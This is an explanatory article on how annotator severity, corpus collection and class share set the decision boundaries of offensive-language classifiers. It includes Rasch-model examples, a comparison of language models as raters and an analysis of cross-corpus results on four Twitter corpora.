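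Kennedy and colleagues estimated how readily each annotator objects and adjusted for it, instead of taking a vote. For their Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 people judged 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was respectful, insulting or dehumanizing, whether it called for violence or genocide, and whether it was hate speech overall.

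The statistical method is the many-facet Rasch model, which psychologists also use for things like essay marking, where some examiners are tougher than others. Its formula is

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - (\delta + \alpha + \tau_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability that a particular rater gives response $k$ to one of the questions about a comment, with the responses in order from least to most hateful. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing a response over the one just below it. Four numbers determine these odds:

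- $\theta$ is the comment's score, which is higher for more hateful comments.
- $\delta$ is the difficulty of the question. It is high for the question about genocide, because a comment has to be extreme before people say yes.
- $\alpha$ is the rater's severity in the measurement sense, so a high $\alpha$ amounts to lenient labelling.
- $\tau_k$ is the response threshold, or how hard it is to move up to a particular response, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree".

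Suppose Anna and Ben both judge whether a comment with a score of 1 is insulting. The question has a difficulty of 0.5 and, to keep things simple, only three responses: disagree, neither and agree. The thresholds are −0.5 for moving from "disagree" to "neither" and 0.5 from "neither" to "agree". Anna's severity is −1 and Ben's is 1.

For Anna, the log-odds of "neither" over "disagree" are $1 - 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2$, and the log-odds of "agree" over "neither" are $1 - 0.5 + 1 - 0.5 = 1$. Ben's log-odds for the same two steps are 0 and −1. The probability of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. "Disagree" has a weight of 1, and each later answer's weight is the previous answer's weight times $e$ to the power of the log-odds between them. Anna's weights are 1, 7.39 and 20.09.

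| Response | Anna (severity −1) | Ben (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagree | 3.5% | 42.2% |
| Neither | 25.9% | 42.2% |
| Agree | 70.5% | 15.5% |

Anna will probably agree that the comment is insulting, and Ben probably won't. A majority vote would count one of them as wrong, but the Rasch model can explain both answers without changing the comment's score.

If we subtract Ben's equation from Anna's, the terms for the comment and the question cancel, leaving only the difference in severity, which is 2. For any comment and question, Anna's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses are therefore $e^2$, or about 7.4, times Ben's.

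The effect of a voting rule can be measured on the same scale. Suppose three raters with a severity of 0 answer a yes-or-no question with a difficulty and threshold of 0. If one objection is enough to label a comment offensive, a comment with a score of −1.35 has an even chance of getting that label. If all three must object, a comment needs a score of 1.35 for an even chance. These cut-points are 2.7 apart, more than the difference between Anna and Ben.

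In real data, we don't know any of the numbers on the right side of the formula in advance. Software estimates them together by finding the values that make the observed answers most likely, which works only if the raters overlap. If Anna and Ben had never judged the same comments, we could add 1 to Anna's severity and to the score of every comment she read without changing the probabilities. We couldn't tell whether Anna was hard to offend or had read mild comments, and class share has the same problem.

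Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator 26 comments, six of them from a shared reference set. They divided the other comments into groups of four and put each group into four different batches, so that chains of shared comments connected the annotators. The estimated reliability was 94% for both the comment scores and the annotators' severities. They also removed annotators who gave poor-quality answers. This approach requires each annotator to be consistent, but not to agree with the others.

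The assumption that one number can describe a rater's severity is weak. In the study by Goyal and colleagues, control raters were less likely than African American raters to see threats but more likely to see insults. A single severity score for each group would hide these differences.

### Language models as raters

People increasingly use language models to label text, so it would be useful to know where the models draw the line. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models answer the Measuring Hate Speech corpus's questions about its 70 reference comments. They fixed the comment scores and question difficulties at the values estimated from human answers, then estimated each model's severity on that scale.

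The last column of the table converts severity into odds. It compares each model's odds of choosing a more hateful response with those of a rater whose severity is 0.

| Model | Severity | Odds relative to a rater at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.18 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.26 | 1.30 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −0.40 | 1.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.43 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.49 | 1.63 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −0.54 | 1.72 |
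| Grok 4.1 | −0.71 | 2.03 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | −0.76 | 2.14 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.27 | 3.56 |

All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median human rater. A corpus they labelled would therefore tend to have a lower cut-point than one labelled by people. In a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have higher severities (correlation 0.52), which brought them closer to people.

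The gap between models and people depends on the question. All nine models labeled comments as hate speech more readily than their overall severity would predict, but they were generally less ready to label comments as dehumanizing or as calls for violence or genocide. One comment described violent actions against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and models labeled it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models labeled it genocidal.

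Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models take the questions about extreme content literally but apply "hate speech" to almost any negative language near the name of a group, possibly because of their safety training. If so, the same model could label strictly when asked for hate speech and leniently when asked to identify the worst of it.

The severities also depend on the prompt. When the researchers reversed the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, four of the models became significantly less likely to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing a more hateful response fell by almost half. Asking one question at a time changed MiniMax M2.5's severity from −0.40 to −1.03. The numbers in the table therefore apply to a model with a particular prompt, and a team that uses a different prompt would need to measure severity again.

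On the hate speech question, the models agreed with each other more than the human raters did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.861 for the models and 0.662 for the humans, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the line the models agreed on was stricter than most people's, which measuring agreement between models would not reveal.

### Comparing comments with each other

Researchers can also avoid cut-points by asking annotators to compare comments. Hada and colleagues did this with best-worst scaling to build Ruddit, a corpus of 6,000 Reddit comments with offensiveness scores from −1 to 1. Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most and least offensive.

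Suppose the four comments are the notice about library hours, the sneer about reading the article, "You're an idiot", and the comment that calls someone vermin. An annotator who picks the vermin comment as the most offensive and the library notice as the least has settled five of the six comparisons, leaving only the order of the sneer and the insult unknown. A strict annotator and a lenient one could easily make the same two choices, even though they would disagree about whether the insult is offensive.

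Each Ruddit comment appeared in eight sets of four comments, and six people judged each set, giving 48 judgements per comment. A comment's score is the proportion of judgements in which people chose it as the most offensive, minus the proportion in which they chose it as the least offensive. A comment with 30 votes for most offensive and 2 for least would score $(30 - 2)/48 = 0.58$.

Measures of agreement don't work well here, because people are expected to disagree when two comments are almost equally offensive. To check the scores, Hada and colleagues randomly split the annotations for each set into two halves and calculated scores from each half. Over 100 random splits, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.88. This is good evidence that another group of similar annotators would produce similar scores. All the annotators lived in the United States, so it is less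 clear what people elsewhere would have chosen.

A reliable score of offensiveness may still be a poor guide to severity. One comment in Ruddit tells supporters of Donald Trump to kill themselves painfully, and scores 0.604. Another uses a string of swear words to tell someone to shut up and leave, and scores 0.958. The instructions covered many kinds of hurtful and aggressive language and encouraged annotators to follow their instincts, and swearing seems to have strongly influenced their ratings. On a scale from harmless to threatening, the first comment might well score higher than the second.

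The scores are also relative to the other comments in the collection. Reddit's moderators had already removed comments that broke the site's rules, and only 25 comments scored in the top tenth of the range. In a corpus full of death threats, "You're an idiot" would be picked as most offensive much less often, and its score would fall. Because nobody has labelled the comments as offensive or not, anyone who uses the scores still has to choose a cut-point.

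### Putting separate corpora on one scale

These methods produce a scale within one corpus, so a Rasch score of 1 or a Ruddit score of 0.5 has no fixed meaning outside the collection it came from. To compare the cut-points of two corpora, we would need to put both on the same scale, which requires the corpora to have something in common.

The most direct way to link the scales of two corpora is to include some of the same comments in both. Suppose three shared comments score 0.2, 1.1 and 2.4 in one corpus and −0.8, 0.1 and 1.4 in the other. Each score is 1.0 lower in the second corpus, so adding 1.0 to all of that corpus's scores puts them on the first corpus's scale. If the last comment had scored 2.9 in the second corpus, no single adjustment would work. The two groups of raters might have understood that comment differently, or the questions might measure different things. With only one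 shared comment, the research teams could not detect the problem.

Sachdeva and Boudol compared a scale based only on human answers with one based only on models' answers. They aligned the two scales using only the question about sentiment. The questions about respect, attacks and insults then had similar spacing on both scales, but the ones about dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the models' scale. The two scales still ranked the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.916. But similar rankings are not enough for comparing thresholds, because an adjustment that works for insults could put the cut-point for threats in the wrong place.

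Shared raters can also connect two corpora, as long as the raters are equally severe on both. Assuming this is risky if one corpus is full of slurs and the other is mostly harmless, or if the forms have different layouts. Mixing comments from both corpora in the same batches would be safer. Best-worst scaling also needs sets of four that include comments from each corpus.

Many older corpora come with only the final labels, which are not enough to estimate any annotator's severity. To compare such corpora, a team could mix samples of comments from each one, collect new ratings, and find the score at which each corpus's original labels switch from "not offensive" to "offensive". That score would estimate the label cut-point and, unlike class share, would not depend on how many abusive comments the collectors had found.

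The new ratings would need to cover everything the original labels cover. Most of the questions in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus ask how a comment treats a group of people, so they don't suit a personal threat such as "I know your street. Tonight I'm going to break your legs." Comparing the Wikipedia corpus with Waseem and Hovy's would require questions that work for both personal abuse and prejudice, and the answers might not fit on a single scale.

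## How does the line in the training labels become the classifier's decision boundary?

Putting two corpora on one scale would show where their annotators drew the line, but a classifier trained on either of them might switch from passing to flagging somewhere else. To find that point, we can rearrange the first section's formula for turning the two raw numbers, $z_1$ for "offensive" and $z_0$ for "not offensive", into a probability:

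$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = z_1 - z_0$$

The log-odds on the left are zero when $p = 0.5$, so the decision boundary runs through the texts for which the two numbers are equal.

A simplified classifier whose only input is a text's severity, $v$, helps show which texts those are. Three properties of a corpus can move this classifier's boundary: the annotators' cut-point, the distance in severity between the offensive and harmless texts, and the class share. Real classifiers take words as input instead of severities, which causes complications discussed later.

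### The label cut-point

Annotators disagree a lot about texts near a cut-point, although the table of five comments in the first section showed each cut-point as a sharp line. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a corpus labelled "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They found that 42.6% of all disagreement was about whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive.

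A gradual cut-point is more realistic. Suppose the chance that a text gets an offensive label rises with severity along an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$r(v) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(v-c)}}$$

Here $c$ is the severity at which the chance is 50%, and $k$ is how steeply the chance rises around that point. The Rasch model that Kennedy and colleagues fitted to their annotators has the same shape for a yes-or-no question. With $k = 2$, the chances are:

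| Severity | Strict labelling ($c = 1$) | Lenient labelling ($c = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (harmless) | 12% | 0.2% |
| 1 (sneer) | 50% | 2% |
| 2 (insult) | 88% | 12% |
| 3 (dehumanizing) | 98% | 50% |
| 4 (threat) | 99.8% | 88% |

Standard training gives the classifier a penalty of $-\ln p$ for each text labelled offensive and $-\ln(1-p)$ for each text labelled harmless. The average penalty for texts of severity $v$ is therefore

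$$L = -r\ln p - (1-r)\ln(1-p)$$

To find the lowest penalty, we set the slope of $L$ to zero:

$$-\frac{r}{p} + \frac{1-r}{1-p} = 0$$

The only solution is $p = r$. The classifier does best if it gives insults a 0.88 probability of being harmful when trained on strict labels and 0.12 when trained on lenient ones. Its probability passes 0.5 where $r$ does, at $v = c$, so its decision boundary is the label cut-point.

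This result does not depend on the number of texts at each severity. If a corpus has 1,000 insults instead of 100, insults count for ten times as much in the total penalty, but the penalty for insults is still lowest at $p = r$. A logistic classifier can match $r$ at every severity at once, so it never has to sacrifice accuracy on insults to do better on threats. Collecting more threats will not move the boundary as long as the annotators label each severity as before.

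Ge, Tang and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023). If the model can reproduce the true relationship between inputs and labels, no other method beats ordinary training by more than a constant factor, even when the new texts are distributed differently from the training texts. Sampling still affects how many labelled texts the classifier needs, because a corpus of threats and library notices contains little information about insults.

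The guarantee fails if the model has the wrong shape. For example, suppose three equally severe raters follow the Rasch model, and one objection is enough to label a comment offensive. The chance of an offensive label is 26 percentage points lower one unit of severity below the 50% point, and 30 points higher one unit above it. A logistic curve is symmetrical, so it can't fit both sides exactly, and it will fit best where the corpus has the most texts. The mismatch is small in this case.

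Real classifiers also match the labels less closely near the cut-point. Two of the models that Muhumuza and colleagues trained were about 80% accurate on posts where the annotators had agreed, but only about 58% accurate on disputed ones. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because the majority label of a disputed post depends partly on who judged it. More worryingly, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence of 0.71 on the borderline posts it got wrong, whereas a well-fitted classifier should be much less confident about posts that divide people.

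### A gap in severity

A corpus can also be harsh because its collectors looked for threats. Suppose half the texts are offensive, and severity follows a bell curve around 0 for harmless texts and around $m$ for offensive texts, both with a standard deviation of 1.

The heights of the two curves at severity $v$ are proportional to $e^{-v^2/2}$ and $e^{-(v-m)^2/2}$. Since the classes are equally common, the odds that a text is offensive are the ratio of the heights, and the log-odds are

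$$-\frac{(v-m)^2}{2} + \frac{v^2}{2} = mv - \frac{m^2}{2}$$

Setting this to zero gives $v = m/2$. The boundary is 1 if the offensive texts centre on ordinary insults ($m = 2$) and 2 if they centre on threats ($m = 4$). Stanford's course notes *Linear Discriminant Analysis (LDA)* derive the same rule for any number of measurements.

This result differs from the earlier one, in which collecting more threats doesn't move the boundary, because the labels are different. Annotators with a fixed cut-point of 1 would usually mark an insult as offensive in any corpus, but in the model with two bell curves, a text at severity 2 has an 88% chance of being offensive when $m = 2$ and a 50% chance when $m = 4$.

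The line in the training labels can become the classifier's decision boundary if the classifier estimates severity imprecisely. For example, suppose a corpus contains only harmless texts at exactly 0 and threats at exactly 4, and the classifier's estimates are typically off by about 1. An estimate of 2 could equally well come from a harmless text that looks unusually rude or a threat that looks unusually mild. The classifier can't classify the text as an insult, because the corpus contained none.

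Adding some insults makes a noticeable difference. If they make up a fifth of the offensive texts, with threats making up the rest, the boundary is where

$$0.8\,e^{4v-8} + 0.2\,e^{2v-2} = 1$$

The solution is $v = 1.68$. A classifier flexible enough to fit this mixture would flag 63% of insults instead of 50%. The average severity of the offensive class is therefore a poor guide to the boundary if a substantial minority of its texts are mild.

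The assumption of equal spread also matters, because an offensive class that ranges from insults to calls for genocide is probably more varied than the harmless one. If the offensive texts have a spread of 1.5 around a centre of 4, the curves cross at 1.75 instead of 2. *Maximizing the magnitude of Strictly Standardized Mean Difference of a Linear Combination* (Zhang, 2026) gives the general formula and a simulated example in which one class was a quarter as common as the other and had about a tenth of the variance. Moving the cut-off from the midpoint to the best position, which was closer to the rare, tightly clustered class, reduced the error rate from 18.5% to 13.0%.

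### Class share

Most corpora are not evenly split. If harmless texts outnumber offensive ones, the odds that a text is offensive fall in proportion at every severity. The log-odds become

$$mv - \frac{m^2}{2} - \ln\frac{\text{harmless share}}{\text{offensive share}}$$

and setting them to zero gives

$$v = \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{m}\ln\frac{\text{harmless share}}{\text{offensive share}}$$

With nine harmless texts for each offensive one, the logarithm is $\ln 9 = 2.197$. The boundary for $m = 2$ is $1 + 2.197/2 = 2.10$, and for $m = 4$ it is $2 + 2.197/4 = 2.55$. The shift is smaller for the harsher corpus because its classes are further apart, so a text's severity is stronger evidence about its class.

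The same correction works on a classifier's probabilities. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) explains, we multiply each class's probability by its new share divided by its old share, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. The classifier in the first section gave a comment a 0.73 probability of being offensive. If that classifier had learned from a balanced corpus and 10% of texts were really offensive, the corrected probability would be 0.23, and the comment would pass.

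Under the boundary formula, doubling the number of harmless texts raises the boundary by 0.35 for $m = 2$ and by 0.17 for $m = 4$. Consistent with this, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) reports that doubling the safe examples made a guard model more permissive.

However, a change in class share moves the boundary in this way only if the mix of severities within each class stays the same. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes "prior probability shift", which meets this condition, from "covariate shift", in which the mix of texts changes but the chance of each label for a given text does not. Which kind of shift occurs often depends on whether texts are selected before or after annotation. Adding comments by blocked users to the Wikipedia corpus before annotation increased its share of offensive comments, but need not have changed how annotators would judge any particular comment.

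When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko balanced the same corpus, they discarded comments because annotators had labelled them normal. Keeping one normal comment in nine multiplies the odds of an offensive label by nine at every severity. If the label curve has a steepness of $k = 2$, this lowers the boundary by $\ln(9)/2$, or 1.10, which fits their finding that the balanced model flagged more.

### Four classifiers on one platform

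Now suppose a platform forbids personal insults. The severity of its forbidden posts follows a bell curve centered at 2, and that of its permitted posts follows one centered at 0, both with a spread of 1. We can use each of the four classifiers on this platform without changing its boundary, $b$.

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the point that is $x$ spreads above its centre. Recall is $\Phi(2-b)$, and the false-flag rate, the proportion of permitted posts that the classifier flags, is $1 - \Phi(b)$.

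| Training corpus | Boundary | Recall | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults, balanced | 1.00 | $\Phi(1.00)$ = 84% | $1-\Phi(1.00)$ = 15.9% |
| Threats, balanced | 2.00 | $\Phi(0)$ = 50% | $1-\Phi(2.00)$ = 2.3% |
| Insults, nine harmless to one | 2.10 | $\Phi(-0.10)$ = 46% | $1-\Phi(2.10)$ = 1.8% |
| Threats, nine harmless to one | 2.55 | $\Phi(-0.55)$ = 29% | $1-\Phi(2.55)$ = 0.5% |

Training on threats instead of insults reduces recall at either class share, from 84% to 50% with balanced corpora and from 46% to 29% with unbalanced ones. But the unbalanced insult corpus also gives lower recall (46%) than the balanced threat corpus (50%), so someone comparing two real corpora could easily mistake an effect of class share for an effect of severity.

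An ordinary test would not reveal that the classifier trained on balanced threats misses half of the platform's forbidden posts. On held-out texts from its own corpus, it has a recall of 98% and a false-flag rate of 2.3%. The classifier trained on balanced insults scores worse on the same kind of test, with 84% and 15.9%, because insults are harder to tell apart from harmless posts. Anyone choosing between the two on these scores would therefore pick the one trained on threats.

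The balanced threat classifier might still be the better choice. If the platform has 1,000 forbidden posts and 9,000 permitted ones, the balanced insult classifier misses 159 and wrongly flags 1,428, or 1,587 mistakes in total. The balanced threat classifier makes 705, almost as few as the 701 made with the best possible boundary, 2.10. Its training texts were too severe and included too high a share of forbidden posts, but these two errors nearly cancel. The platform has to decide whether a missed insult and a wrongly flagged post should count equally.

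*Directions in Abusive Language Training Data* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) warns that training on an even split of abusive and other texts risks producing a classifier that predicts abuse about half the time. On this platform, the balanced insult classifier would flag 23% of posts and the balanced threat classifier 7%, when the correct figure is 10%. A classifier would predict abuse about half the time only if it could hardly distinguish the two classes.

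Class share also does more damage when the classes are close together. Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué (2026), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Taxonomy of Imbalance in Binary Classification*, give a formula for the share of the rarer class that a classifier misses on data like its own training data. Leaving out their adjustment for the size of the training set, it is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{m}{2} + \frac{\ln \eta}{m}\right)$$

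where $\eta$ is the number of common examples per rare one. Going from an even split to nine to one raises the share of missed texts from 16% to 54% when $m = 2$, but only from 2.3% to 7.3% when $m = 4$.

### When the gap is empty

The model's bell curves overlap, so it always has a few texts at every severity. A real corpus might have none between a sneer at 1 and a dehumanizing post at 3. Every boundary in that gap classifies the training data perfectly, so the labels alone do not determine which one the classifier learns. On the platform above, recall would be 84% with a boundary at 1 and 16% with a boundary at 3.

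When many boundaries fit the training labels, the training method may favour one of them. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, ordinary training of a logistic classifier gradually moves the boundary to the position furthest from the closest examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, describes this as picking one solution out of infinitely many that fit the data perfectly.

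On a single severity scale, it is possible to see why. Let $w$ be the steepness of the classifier's curve, and suppose $n_0$ harmless texts sit at the lower edge of the gap, $a$, and $n_1$ offensive texts at the upper edge, $z$. Once $w$ is large, the penalty is roughly

$$n_0 e^{-w(b-a)} + n_1 e^{-w(z-b)}$$

because texts further from the boundary contribute almost nothing. Finding the minimum over $b$ gives

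$$b = \frac{a+z}{2} + \frac{\ln(n_0/n_1)}{2w}$$

The first term is the midpoint of the gap, and the second is the shift due to class share. Training can always reduce the penalty by making the curve steeper, so $w$ keeps growing and the second term shrinks toward zero. With nine harmless texts for every harmful one, the shift is 0.27 when $w = 4$ and 0.03 when $w = 40$. For a gap from 1 to 3, the boundary therefore approaches 2.

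Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether something similar happens in neural networks. They trained networks to tell photographs of cats from dogs and made mistakes on one class count up to 256 times as much as mistakes on the other. Early in training, this weighting strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After enough training, the effect almost disappeared in the standard networks, even when the researchers had deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, got similar results in a smaller replication. However, weights still moved the boundary of a logistic classifier after 10,000 passes through data it could not separate.

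Class share still matters for neural networks. Byrd and Lipton found that removing training images from one class had a lasting effect on predictions, and that reweighting the remaining images did not undo it. Developers also usually stop training harmful-language classifiers long before the effect of weights would fade. When Byrd and Lipton trained BERT, a widely used language model, on a set of sentence pairs, the most heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the data to stabilize. They note that people normally train BERT for three or four passes, and Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used two.

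A large network is not guaranteed to place its boundary at the midpoint of the severity gap either. The proof by Soudry and colleagues mainly concerns straight boundaries, and it measures distance between the model's representations of texts, not between their severities. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) points out that a pre-trained model has probably learned that slurs and profanity are offensive before it is trained on any labels. If its representation of "You're an idiot" is closer to that of a threat than to that of a notice about library hours, it may flag the insult even though the labelled corpus contained no insults. A harsher corpus therefore may not always produce a more permissive classifier.

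### Learning words instead of severity

The representations of texts differ in vocabulary and topic as well as severity. A second measurement is enough to show what can go wrong. Let $s$ be the amount of slurs and swearing in a text, scaled so that it has a spread of 1 in each class and varies independently of severity within it. Harmless texts centre on 0 for both measurements. Offensive texts, which the collectors found by searching for slurs, centre on 2 for severity and 4 for swearing. With equal class shares, the log-odds are

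$$2v + 4s - \frac{2^2 + 4^2}{2} = 2v + 4s - 10$$

The boundary is therefore $v = 5 - 2s$. The classifier flags a text without swearing only if its severity reaches 5, so it doesn't flag "I know your street. Tonight I'm going to break your legs". With $s = 2$, the boundary is 1, and with $s = 3$, the classifier flags even a completely friendly post. The classifier has no single severity threshold, and an average one could be misleading.

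Something like this happened to the classifier that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained on the Wikipedia corpus. They used a program to group texts into topics by vocabulary, and one topic consisted mostly of swear words and insults. Annotators had labelled 97% of the Wikipedia comments in it toxic. When applied to tweets from Founta's corpus, the classifier flagged all the abusive tweets in that topic but passed only 26% of the normal ones, compared with 96% of normal tweets overall. The 26% is rough because the topic contained only about 50 normal tweets, but the drop is very large.

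Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also trained classifiers only on comments about Wikipedia's own business, such as citations and deleted pages. These classifiers wrongly flagged many more normal tweets than classifiers trained on other topics did. The researchers attribute this to the harmless training examples, which were nearly all about editing an encyclopedia, so the classifiers treated texts that didn't resemble them as toxic. The cut-point was the same for all topics, and the proportion of examples in each class was the same within each comparison.

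*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the AutoMod filter on the streaming site Twitch, found a similar pattern in a commercial system. Nearly 73% of the harmless texts that AutoMod wrongly flagged in one dataset contained profanity. This suggests that the filter relies on swear words, but the figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common profanity was in the dataset's other harmless texts. In another dataset, AutoMod's recall fell as the auditors widened the hateful class to include texts that fewer annotators found offensive. A high severity threshold would produce that result, but so would a reliance on swear words if the added texts contained fewer of them.

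### Severe posts that the rules allow

Some posts look severe but break no rules, such as "He said he'd break my legs tonight, so I called the police". Take a corpus of 1,000 texts with 100 threats and 900 permitted texts, and suppose 90 of the permitted ones are reports like this, with the same measured severity as the threats. At severity 4, there are then 100 offensive texts for every 90 permitted ones, so the classifier should flag them only narrowly. The boundary is where the remaining 810 harmless texts balance the surplus of 10 threats:

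$$4v - 8 = \ln\frac{810}{10}$$

This gives $v = 3.10$, up from 2.55 without the reports. Recall on a platform whose forbidden posts centre on severity 2 falls from 29% to 14%. With 110 reports instead of 90, permitted texts would outnumber threats even at severity 4, and a classifier that used only severity would flag nothing. A real classifier could avoid this by learning to recognise reports, if the corpus had enough of them.

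The opposite problem arises when the platform has such posts and the corpus doesn't. A classifier with a boundary of 2.55 would flag 93% of reports centred on 4. Kennedy and colleagues mention counterspeech as a common source of false positives in hate speech models. Counterspeech answers hate speech and may repeat some of its language.

### When a harsher corpus makes a classifier more permissive

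The claim that harsher training examples leave milder abuse unflagged is most likely to hold when the cause is lenient labelling. If the corpus contains many insults that annotators labelled harmless, a well-fitted classifier will not flag them, regardless of the proportion of each class that the collectors' search produced.

If the harshness comes from selective collection, the claim also requires that the corpus have few mild but offensive texts and that the classifier not have already learned from other text that insults resemble threats. The two corpora should have similar harmless texts, vocabulary and class shares, and the operating threshold must stay at the same probability. The result also depends on what the platform forbids. If it allows insults and forbids only threats centred on 4, a boundary of 2 gives a recall of 98%, and lowering the boundary to 1 would mostly add false flags.

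When these conditions fail, a classifier trained on a harsher corpus can flag more texts than one trained on a milder corpus. This happens most easily when the harsher corpus has a larger share of offensive texts. A balanced corpus of insults has a boundary of 1, and a corpus of threats would need about 55 offensive texts for every harmless one to fall below it. But an insult corpus with nine harmless texts for each insult has a boundary of 2.10, and a corpus of threats would fall below that with fewer than about 1.5 harmless texts per threat. This is realistic, since 88.3% of MLMA's English tweets count as offensive. A corpus of threats with that share would have a boundary of 1.49. On the platform that forbids insults, the threat-trained classifier would then have a recall of 69% instead of the insult-trained classifier's 46%, and a false-flag rate of 6.8% instead of 1.8%.

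Unusually bland harmless texts have a similar effect. If they centre on $h$ instead of 0 and the classes are balanced, the boundary is $(h+m)/2$. A corpus that contrasts threats at 4 with supportive messages at −2 has a boundary of 1, the same as a corpus that contrasts insults with ordinary posts. If the supportive messages were at −3, the boundary would be 0.5, and the classifier would flag 31% of ordinary harmless posts.

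Violent vocabulary could cause over-flagging too. In the Wikipedia topic that contained physical threats, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko found that "die" and "kill" were the most frequent content words in the offensive comments. A classifier trained on many such threats and on harmless texts that rarely mention death might flag "this heat is going to kill me" but not "You're an idiot".

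## What happens when a classifier trained on one corpus is tested on another?

A cross-corpus test trains a classifier on one corpus and counts its mistakes on another. If classifiers learn the cut-point of their training labels, one trained on lenient labels should miss much of the milder abuse in a strictly labelled corpus, and one trained on strict labels should flag too much of a lenient corpus. Scores tend to fall in these tests. *PersonaHate* (2026) still describes strong results on one corpus and poor transfer to others as a common failure of hate speech detectors. But most studies report accuracy or F1, which combine missed abuse and false alarms, and either score can fall for several reasons besides severity.

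### Four Twitter corpora

In 2019, Swamy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on each of four Twitter corpora: Waseem and Hovy's, Davidson's, Founta's and OLID. They merged each corpus's labels into "offensive" and "not offensive", set aside a fifth of the tweets for testing, and ran every classifier on every test set. The classifier trained on Waseem and Hovy's corpus was 90.4% accurate on its own test set but 56.3% on Davidson's.

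It therefore got 43.7% of Davidson's test tweets wrong. Only 16.8% of those tweets are harmless, so even if it wrongly flagged all of them, the other mistakes must be offensive tweets that it passed. As 83.2% of the tweets are offensive, the share it missed is at least

$$\frac{43.7 - 16.8}{83.2} = 32\%$$

The macro-F1 score, 0.530, narrows this down further. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $t$ the share of all test tweets that the classifier correctly flags, and $u$ the share that it correctly passes. Then $t + u = a$, and

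$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{t}{2t + 1 - a} + \frac{u}{2u + 1 - a}$$

Only one pair of values satisfies both equations and fits the class share. Dividing $t$ by the offensive share gives a recall of 50%, and dividing $u$ by the harmless share gives a false-flag rate of 12%. The table shows the results of the same calculation for all sixteen tests, with recall before the slash and the false-flag rate after it.

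| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 81% / 6% | 50% / 12% | 23% / 5% | 37% / 18% |
| Davidson | 50% / 13% | 98% / 11% | 90% / 6% | 44% / 10% |
| Founta | 32% / 13% | 84% / 19% | 92% / 5% | 58% / 11% |
| OLID | 45% / 20% | 85% / 30% | 93% / 8% | 70% / 15% |

These figures are estimates, but the ones for OLID can be checked. Swamy and colleagues also ran an OLID-trained classifier over the other corpora in full and reported how much of each class it flagged. In Davidson's corpus it flagged 87% of the offensive and hateful tweets and 31% of the harmless ones, close to the 85% and 30% in the table.

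The scope of Waseem and Hovy's labels explains the top row better than a very high severity threshold does. Their criteria cover even mild prejudice, while personal insults and threats belong to their "none" class. A classifier trained on those labels learns to label abuse as "none" if it is neither racist nor sexist, however severe it is.

Founta's corpus and OLID make a better comparison, because both come from Twitter and about a third of the tweets in each are offensive. OLID's definition is broader, since it includes veiled insults and any profanity, while Founta's "abusive" label requires strongly impolite, rude or hurtful language. On all four test sets, the OLID-trained classifier flagged more of the offensive tweets and more of the harmless ones than the Founta-trained classifier. This looks like a lower decision boundary, because a classifier that was merely worse would have caught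 less abuse. But the corpora also differ in size and topic, and OLID's rule about profanity could produce the same result by making the classifier more sensitive to swearing.

Swamy and colleagues concluded instead that corpora with a larger share of offensive tweets generalise better. Their main example is Davidson's corpus, and the classifier trained on it did score best on Waseem and Hovy's test set among the three trained on other corpora. On OLID, however, the Founta-trained classifier did better than the Davidson-trained one (macro-F1 of 0.745, against 0.685), although its training corpus had a much smaller offensive share. Class share also doesn't explain why the Davidson-trained classifier flagged so little of OLID. All else being equal, training on a corpus that is 83% offensive should have given it a low threshold for flagging tweets. It may have relied on the slurs that Davidson's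 team had searched for, which are rare in OLID. Swamy and colleagues searched OLID for terms from Hatebase and got only 55 hits for sexist terms and 567 for racist ones.

### Swearing or severity?

The OLID-trained classifier flagged 97% of the "abusive" tweets in Founta's corpus but only 78% of the "hateful" ones. In Davidson's corpus the rates were almost equal, at 87% for offensive language and 84% for hate speech. If hatred of a group is usually worse than ordinary rudeness, a classifier that tracks severity should flag it at least as often.

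The likely reason is wording. Founta's "abusive" class is defined by profanity, which OLID's annotators always marked as offensive, whereas a hateful tweet may contain none. Swamy and colleagues suggest that the missed hateful tweets contained implicit sexism or sarcasm. Hateful tweets can also be mild, so severity could still play a part, but a severity threshold alone would not easily produce this order.

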